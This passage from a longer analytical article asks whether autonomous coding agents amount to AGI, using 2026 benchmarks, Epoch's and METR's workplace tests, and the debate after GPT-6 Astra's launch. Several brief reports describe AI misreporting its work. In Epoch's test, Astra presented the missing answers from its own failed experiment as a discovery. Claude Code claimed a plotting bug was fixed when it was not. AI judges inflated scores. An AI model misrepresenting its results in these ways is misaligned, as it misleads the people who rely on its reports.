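Willison's and Shambaugh's jobs support premise 1, although both men gave some direction. Sequoia has premise 2 in mind when it describes a search for a job candidate in the same terms as a programming task. Premise 2 also fits Minsky's view that solving any really hard problem means inventing smaller ones.

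The best evidence for premise 3 is what people did with coding agents besides writing software. In *Among the Agents*, from January 2026, Ball explains that these agents work through the command line, a way of controlling a computer by typing text instead of clicking. Language models are good with text, so this gives them access to most of what a computer can do. Ball had used agents to send invoices, collect state bills about AI, and build a model that predicts American corn yields. Lambert reports that others were using Claude Code to manage their email and calendars. The same access also lets an agent delete all of a user's files by mistake, with one short command and no confirmation prompt.

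Premise 4 generalizes Seidoh Worley's remark about the sandwich. Lambert's example is more practical. When Claude Code makes a mistake or does something he dislikes, he adds a reminder to a file the agent reads, and he says this begins to feel like continual learning. Premise 4 holds only if such workarounds are enough for most computer work.

Premise 6 is a choice of definition, so no experiment with coding agents could confirm it. The *Nature* comment supports leaving the body out of the definition. It cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, replied that if general intelligence means doing almost everything cognitive that humans do, controlling a body might be part of it. Nilsson's list of jobs included cleaning, which takes more than skill with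 a computer.

Premise 5 requires competence in most kinds of computer work, so a specialist such as AlphaGo doesn't qualify as AGI under this argument. Ball did not fully endorse the conclusion. In January he wrote that coding agents met "some definitions" of AGI, and he called them "infant AGI".

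## Does autonomy in programming show general intelligence? Objections and measurements, 2026

The argument that a coding agent with a suitable harness is AGI depends most on its fifth premise, that such an agent can achieve delegated goals in most kinds of computer work about as well as a competent person. Willison's parser and Shambaugh's plotting bug couldn't establish this, because both were programming jobs. During 2026 several organizations measured the length of the jobs that agents can finish, and a few gave them other kinds of work.

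### How long a job an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

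A time horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. METR uses the time a person needs as a measure of difficulty, and the agent might finish the same task in one hour.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates the horizon. Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written in terms of odds:

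p / (1 − p) = (h / t)<sup>k</sup>

- **p** is the chance that the model succeeds.
- **t** is the length of the task for a person.
- **h** is the model's time horizon at 50 percent success.
- **k** is how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the right side is 1 and the chance is 50 percent. Doubling a task's length divides the odds by the same number whether the task grows from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

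Two points on the curve are enough to find k. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours (720 minutes) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that persuaded Seidoh Worley that AGI had arrived. The model's horizon at 80 percent success was about 70 minutes. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (720/70)<sup>k</sup>, and k is about 0.59. For a 40-hour job, the odds are then (12/40)<sup>0.59</sup>, or about 0.49 to 1, which is a chance of roughly one in three.

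| Length of the task for a person | Predicted chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 18% |

The last two rows are extrapolations and may be well off. METR's range for the 12-hour figure was 5 to 66 hours. With the same k, the chance of success on a 40-hour job could be anywhere from about 22 to 57 percent. The range was so wide because METR had few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

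The value of k matters too. In May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, gives the same model 4 hours at 80 percent. Those two points give a k of 1 and a 29 percent chance of success on a 40-hour job, slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6. Mythos probably wasn't the worse model for long jobs, but the measurements weren't good enough to rank the two at that length.

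METR then added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

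These results support the argument's first premise, that a coding agent can complete a substantial programming job by itself. A 27-hour horizon corresponds to more than three working days of skilled labor, although the agent still fails at half the tasks of that length.

Critics of the measure mostly object to what people infer from it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that some enthusiasts took METR's chart as evidence that AGI was close, though the tasks covered only programming and AI research and the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* discusses several differences between the tasks and real work, which METR itself had listed. A computer could score every task, none involved cooperating or competing with other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource or punished mistakes. Witkin also thinks the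 group of people METR timed was too small and too close to METR's circle.

### The same kind of work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents autonomously completed tasks from the company's actual research work, grouped by how long each would have taken a person.

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
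| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents succeeded at close to half of tasks around three hours long. METR's best figure a month later was 27 hours, about nine times as long.

Part of this gap may come from differences between the people whose working times are used to measure the tasks, rather than between the agents. Naam points out that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist who already knows the area might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, a task it rates at three hours could take METR's programmer a day or more.

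Naam thinks the rest of the gap is much larger than that. Using OpenAI's and Google's data, he calculates that agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He compares these with horizons projected from benchmark scores, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the projected horizons aren't measurements and his OpenAI figure includes his own correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks. But a tenfold difference in human speed wouldn't explain a gap even half that size, and real work at these companies clearly includes much that METR's older tasks left out.

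OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35 percent at launching it, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that can port a parser in an evening may therefore still be unreliable at other programming jobs, which makes a few impressive successes weaker evidence of broad ability, even within programming.

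Anthropic's staff gave METR a similar account of their work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they said research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though they saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Even so, METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, probably because of AI assistance. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the details.

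### Programming is one field

The most obvious objection to calling a coding agent AGI is that programming is one field among thousands. Supporters such as Ball reply that code can operate anything a computer can, so an agent that programs well has access to nearly all computer work.

They are right about access, because the argument's third premise requires only that an agent be able to attempt nearly every computer task, and by late 2026 that was hard to deny. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills out online forms, updates customer records, organizes a calendar, drafts email, and installs and tests software. The model completed 72.6 percent of a standard set of computer-use tasks, at about 40 minutes each.

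The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale Labs, tests how well AI does 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in all. They include architecture, animation, audio, product design, data analysis and web apps. One project requires a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a bathroom, all made from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. Human graders compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work.

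The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the professional standard on 16.1 percent of the projects, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent. The best agent at the index's launch, less than eight months earlier, had reached it on 2.5 percent, so agents were improving very quickly but still failed at about five projects in six.

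The testers ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the same harnesses programmers use, and also let them operate graphical programs. This is close to the "suitable harness" that the argument requires. If the abilities behind good programming were enough for other computer work once an agent had the tools, Fable 5 should have done much better.

A supporter can fairly object to the standard, because a specialist produced the human version of each project. An average adult would probably fail at nearly all 240, which range from jewelry design to sound editing, and might score below 16 percent. The index therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 is less general than a typical person. It does count against the fifth premise, because that premise is about competent work, and a typical person couldn't draw a floor plan to the standard a paying client expects either.

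Todd did compare AI with ordinary people. In spring 2026, when the leading models were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, he listed things they did worse than almost all humans:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- handling images and space, including simple web navigation and piloting a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them
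- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be in a statement

He added that the best models couldn't match children at the video game Pokémon.

Some of this list was outdated within months. GPT-6 Astra's results show that web navigation was no longer much of an obstacle. According to Anthropic's announcement, as reported in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, could control physical robots well enough to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Like Pokémon, it is a long game that requires planning.

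These later results are also the best support for the second premise, that the abilities agents use in programming aren't specific to programming. Fable 5.2 completed some robot tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for, whereas a program like Deep Blue could not have acquired any comparable ability.

AI models' abilities still don't rise together the way people's do. Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch, found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model at software. The difference was small, and both models were excellent at both subjects. The gap is much larger between work that a computer can check and work that it can't.

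### Most work has no tests

Willison's agent had thousands of tests that showed what was still broken, but a person choosing a research topic or designing a poster has no comparable check. According to this objection, coding agents look generally intelligent because it is unusually easy to check whether software works.

In early 2026, one of Seidoh Worley's readers wrote that Claude Opus 4 had planned and monitored its own coding work so competently that the reader expected it to cope with almost anything. But it got confused and floundered in even slightly unfamiliar situations, and the reader concluded that its ability to manage its own thinking was specialized to a few fields. Opus 4.6 seemed better, but the reader still thought it would probably do badly in subjects other than code and mathematics, especially abstract ones with poor feedback.

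One explanation is how companies train models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, notes that reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics but is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

METR included some tasks of that sort in November. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is the work METR's own staff do, and the staff members who judged the results found none of them useful. The same models could finish half of METR's 27-hour technical tasks. Models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

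Supporters reply that people also do badly at work with poor feedback, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Supporters also argue that a company can often make vague work checkable, for example by listing what a good report must contain and having a second model compare each draft with the list.

The first reply is reasonable for very hard judgments, such as which philosophical argument is best. It's less convincing for ordinary professional judgment, since METR's employees do design useful evaluations.

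The problem with the second reply is the second model. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with AI judges, and The Decoder reports that the judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the underlying three-dimensional model was faulty. A grader could discover this only by inspecting the three-dimensional model in the right software, and agents are poor at that kind of work. An agent that relied on such a judge would stop too early, as Claude Code did when it announced that it had fixed Shambaugh's plot.

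### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch tested the fifth premise more directly by giving models the work its employees do. Mantell and Stewart describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. For each task, the staff wrote a rubric listing the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. People graded the results, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

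The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against reading this score as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what the models could do. In another, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to design one in the same style. It put so much on the chart that readers would have struggled to find the point, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

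The argument's fourth premise is that failures come from missing information, tools or instructions. These two mistakes don't fit it well, because Astra had the data that showed its setup had failed, and Fable had plenty of examples of good charts.

In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, a large difference in usefulness that did not show up in Epoch's index of many benchmarks, where the two were roughly tied.

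Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. This last weakness is especially serious for an autonomous agent, which has no reason to keep improving its work if it can't tell good work from bad.

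The result that no model passed any task slightly understates what the models can do. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate that step. As with the freelance jobs on Upwork, this left the tasks that AI does badly. A fair count would have included the chart task and marked it as passed.

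Epoch is also a small organization with demanding standards, and research about AI isn't typical office work. The models might have done better on a test built from the jobs of bookkeepers or travel agents. Still, this is one of the few cases where people who know a job well checked whether an agent could do it. The models did best at coding and data analysis, as one would expect if the objection about checkable work is right.

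### Notes in place of learning

Goertzel, Nilsson and Voss all expected a general intelligence to learn new kinds of work and get better with practice. Between jobs, a coding agent keeps only text, such as Lambert's file of reminders for Claude Code.

By September 2026 this arrangement was more sophisticated. OpenAI says Codex with GPT-6 Astra keeps notes as it moves from one stretch of text to the next, and can search the earlier stretches. Supporters of the AGI claim say this is learning in every way that matters to an employer. Another of Seidoh Worley's readers thought that notepads, stored skills and groups of agents that check each other were already a weak kind of continual learning.

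Notes can partly replace memory by telling an agent, for example, that a client dislikes blue or that a certain test fails on Mondays. They are less useful for conveying skill. Someone who had only read an expert's notes on riding a bicycle still wouldn't be able to ride one. Epoch's graphic design task suggests that models have a similar difficulty with taste, since Fable 5.1 had the examples but didn't learn what made them good.

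Agents can learn within a job, though. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do in them, GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Chollet wanted to measure this kind of efficiency. No one has yet shown that an agent that learns quickly in an afternoon is noticeably better at a job after six months of doing it, as a human employee would be.

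How much the problem of lasting learning matters depends on whether better harnesses can solve it. One reader, who thought AGI was still some way off, attributed the problem to the design of language models, said larger models wouldn't fix it, and guessed that a solution might take six months or six years. The same reader doubted that a system could be close to transforming the world if it needed help after about 12 hours' worth of human work. The point about learning still applied in November, though the 12-hour figure was out of date by then.

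Todd answers the general appeal to harnesses in two ways. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' basic skills, which Epoch's examples support. He also argues that if only the right harness is missing, AGI doesn't exist until someone builds it. One of Seidoh Worley's readers accepted this and called AGI "latent", meaning that people could build it without any fundamentally new technology. That claim is more careful than "AGI is here", and a coding agent is decent evidence for it. But it is also a prediction, and on the Remote Labor Index, adding tools for graphical software was not enough.

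### Someone else's goals

One objection is that a coding agent only pursues aims a person gives it, but this is equally true of most employees. Coding agents do, however, need more detailed instructions than employees. Willison told Codex what to build, which tests it had to pass and which library to copy. METR's staff start from something more like "find out whether these models are dangerous" and have to decide for themselves what would count as finding out. The models did badly at this kind of decision when METR asked them to design evaluations.

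The objection about goals is strongest when it concerns how precisely a goal must be specified, rather than who sets it. A system that can pursue only well-specified goals needs a person to do part of the job first, often the part that requires the most judgment. Epoch found a similar division in research planning, where the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

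Running a business combines these difficulties. The goal of making money is easy to state, but the person in charge has to decide almost everything about how to reach it. A business also involves other people with their own aims, who were absent from METR's original tasks. One of Seidoh Worley's readers wouldn't call anything AGI until it could found a company and run it for years, and in early 2026 thought that any language model that tried would "crash and burn". Todd wrote that models were worse than almost all humans at managing a vending machine when someone was trying to scam them.

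By November some people were more hopeful. Zvi reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, hack some hardware and do original academic research. Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI" or "almost" AGI. An AI that starts a business in an afternoon has done the part that resembles programming, such as building a website and setting up payments. Suleyman's test, turning $100,000 into $1 million, is harder to pass with a short period of good work, because customers, suppliers and competitors take months to respond and some will try to take advantage of the AI.

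### Sufficient and necessary

Autonomy in programming is not sufficient for AGI, at least if AGI has to do most kinds of work competently. The models of November 2026 could finish days of skilled technical work by themselves, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Even with graphical tools, Fable 5 satisfied professional graders on about one freelance project in six. Someone who uses a lower standard, as Agüera y Arcas does, can still call these models AGI, but the case would rest on the range of tasks they can attempt, and the long programming jobs would add little to it.

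A broader version of the delegated-goal criterion withstands the objections. Under this version, an agent would count as general if it could take any goal that people normally give to someone working at a computer, including badly specified ones, and usually finish the job as well as a competent worker. Denying that such an agent was general would be strange, unless one thinks AGI also needs a body, consciousness or aims of its own. An agent would have to demonstrate this ability outside programming, and the most useful demonstrations would be in work for which nobody has written tests.

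There is a better case that autonomy is **necessary**, provided that it means the ability to work without direction and not permission to do so. Most jobs contain long stretches in which nobody supplies the next step, so a system that always needs to be told the next step can't do those jobs, however good its answers are. The requirement follows from definitions based on work, such as Nilsson's and the OpenAI Charter's.

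The oracle in the *Nature* comment is the main challenge to this, but a good enough oracle could do long jobs if someone ran it in a loop, asking "What should happen next?" at each step. If it kept failing at those jobs, it would be answering an ordinary question badly, and that would be a gap in its intelligence. So even people who define general intelligence without mentioning autonomy have reason to expect autonomy in any system that meets their definition.

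General intelligence doesn't require autonomy in *programming*. Most adults can't program, yet they are generally intelligent. An AI that had never seen code but could learn to run a school, a kitchen and a law office would have a much better claim to be called AGI than Codex did in December 2025, as long as it could also be taught to program.

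## The "AGI era" announcement and the response, September to December 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, based his claim about AGI on computer use as well as programming. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, he emphasized the model's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he thought this ability could mark the start of the "AGI era".

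### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

"For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He was more cautious when speaking for the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that he left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had the contractual effect it once had under the Microsoft agreement, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this answer and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).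 Business Standard points out that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI.

Brockman was also unsure which model should count as the first AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere between the model before Astra and the one after it. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognize.

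None of these remarks includes a test for AGI. Brockman had come closer to one in the spring, when he said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. He expected that AGI would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This is close to the fifth premise of the argument for coding agents, and OpenAI's own test results are relevant to that premise.

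A few days before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast. Information Age reports that he also said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talked more about a continuous climb toward superintelligence. Altman and Brockman disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both thought many people would count current models as AGI, and neither offered a definition for judging whether those people were right.

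On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), he had declared AGI's arrival twice before, including in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman's test was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). "I think it's now," Huang answered, adding that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. He had in mind an agent whose app is briefly popular, and said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia.

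Fridman's test is hard to pass, but it covers little of what people mean by "general". One well-timed app could make a company worth $1 billion, but that would show almost nothing about whether the app's creator could do other work. No AI had passed the test by September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra might be able to build such a company, but that this was still hypothetical. Huang's new post didn't mention the test.

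### How well Astra uses a computer

AI agents have mostly reached other software through connectors, pieces of code that somebody has to write for each program, and many programs don't allow them. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use was "almost this universal connector", since an agent that can read a screen and click can use whatever a person can. Dean Ball had made a similar argument in January about agents that type commands. Computer use extends that argument to software that only works with a mouse.

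Three of the tests on OpenAI's launch page measure how well Astra does this kind of work.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best | Best Anthropic model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |

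The OSWorld score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra didn't necessarily complete 72.6 percent of the tasks. Business Standard argues that tests like these matter for AGI because a model has to keep pursuing a goal through many decisions and corrections. The tests therefore come close to testing the delegated-goal criterion outside programming.

The scores show rapid progress, especially on AutomationBench, where Astra more than doubled its predecessor's result. They don't show that Astra is the system Brockman described in the spring, one that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2, below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If Astra had crossed a threshold for general intelligence, Fable 5.1 probably had too.

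Goertzel, who had helped popularize the term AGI, tried Astra and told Musser that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing a skilled person's work faster doesn't disqualify a system from being AGI, since most definitions require only human-level ability. The lack of creativity is a better objection if he meant a kind of creativity that ordinary people have.

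### A game without instructions

The most widely quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of tests that Chollet began in 2019. Its organizers, the ARC Prize Foundation, define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the test works. It consists of simple turn-based games that the player has never seen and that come without instructions. The player has to:

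1. try actions and see what they do
2. work out rules that predict what will happen next
3. infer what counts as winning
4. plan a way to win, and change the plan when something unexpected happens

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games, and found that people could solve every one. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Astra beat this baseline on nearly every level, using 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. The organizers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could win. They now think that a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has learned how a game works.

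These games require more than the delegated-goal criterion in one respect. Nobody tells the player what the goal is, whereas Willison told Codex exactly what to build. Astra's result is therefore some evidence against the objection that agents can pursue only goals that people have specified in detail. But each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, while a METR employee trying to find out whether a model is dangerous can't be sure there is a right answer to discover.

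Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9 percent in another. The difference came from the harness, which determined what the model could keep from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's standard harness gave Astra all the information it needed to solve each game, along with any notes it had kept, but not the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. A person in the same position would forget their thoughts after every turn and have to rely on a notepad. Astra took good notes. In one game it invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" meant a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms.

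The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
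| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter made much more difference than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points more than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness. This suggests that part of the benefit came from keeping the conversation itself, since a model set to do no extra reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. The best run in the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

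News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web, which had made this comparison itself, explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

### Does the harness count?

Whether Astra passed ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether AGI is a property of a model alone or of a model with its harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. Astra was still far from doing so.

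Brockman thinks the whole system is what matters. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, he replied that it was a detail whether the system stored memories in the model's weights or on a "scratchpad". He cared whether the system could learn from its user and adapt.

Brockman has the better argument about memory within a game. The people who set the human baseline remembered their thoughts between moves, so letting Astra retain its reasoning makes the comparison fairer. The adapter also doesn't reveal how to play, and OpenAI states that the settings it changed do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Unlike ANALOGY in the 1960s, Astra was not programmed with a solution method.

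ARC Prize also tried a harness that did much more than preserve memory. Called PRO-LONG, it let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no computer to program. The result is less useful for comparing Astra with people, but it is good evidence of what a coding agent can do in an unfamiliar situation, because Astra decided which programs it needed.

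It seems reasonable to judge the whole system as long as it uses the same harness for every kind of task. If engineers have to build a new harness for each job, some of the generality belongs to the engineers. Astra may need less of this help than earlier models did. OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to show their models the right way to do things at the company, and Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these now made Astra's work worse.

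The fourth premise of the argument for coding agents was that failures come from missing information, tools or instructions that a better harness could supply. ARC-AGI-3 supports this most clearly, because changing the harness removed nearly all of Astra's failures on it. But the premise doesn't hold for every kind of failure. A month later, Epoch found Astra presenting the results of its own faulty experiment as a discovery, and better memory would not obviously have prevented that.

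### What the critics asked for

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it launched the test that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its reason is that the test's games have closed, predictable rules, while the real world is complex and open-ended.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only some parts of intelligence. He said he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That is a fair challenge because it requires only ordinary human ability, but Walsh didn't name such a task, so his claim remains a prediction. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions instead. OpenAI has described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked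 which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show why it matters to specify the tools and memory.

On September 10, the AGI Society, which is associated with the research field's conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The tests it covers range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, to Nilsson's employment test and robot tasks such as making coffee. For the imitation game, the paper could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on a number of the other abilities, so on those points the case for AGI was untested rather than refuted.

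The AGI Society also warned against adding together the achievements of separate systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The result shows considerable progress by OpenAI, but Astra did not solve the problem. The same caution applies to a set of specialized agents that together cover many jobs.

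Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did, though Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the next trading day. Marcus's complaint about missing definitions is stronger because it would hold even if Huang had nothing to gain. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

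Marcus did have a test to offer. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up ten tasks for a bet about AI's abilities at the end of 2027. Doing at least eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks are substantially different from one another, so a system couldn't reach eight by being excellent at programming alone. Roytburg mentions three of them:

- laughing at the right moments in a movie
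- mastering a new video game within hours
- writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay

She presents the list as a way to make Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" more concrete. Most such adults could follow the movie and many could learn the game, but hardly any could write the screenplay. The list also includes writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. Someone who could do everything except those three would score seven out of ten, one short of the threshold.

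The research firm Forrester therefore has a good case when it accuses critics of moving AGI "out toward superintelligence". Marcus had helped write a definition based on a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with a list that almost every well-educated adult would fail. In his defense, he and Brundage described eight successes as strong evidence *for* generality, so a system that fell short could still be general, just as a person could. Passing the test would convince a skeptic, but failing it is a poor reason to deny that something is AGI.

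Forrester's own standard has the opposite fault. In August 2025 the firm defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously "across domains" by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It divided AGI into stages and in September 2026 announced that Astra had reached the first, "competent AGI". Astra did well on tool-building because of the programs it wrote during ARC-AGI-3. It barely passed on learning because it forgets what it learned when a run ends, and Forrester considered its collaboration weak.

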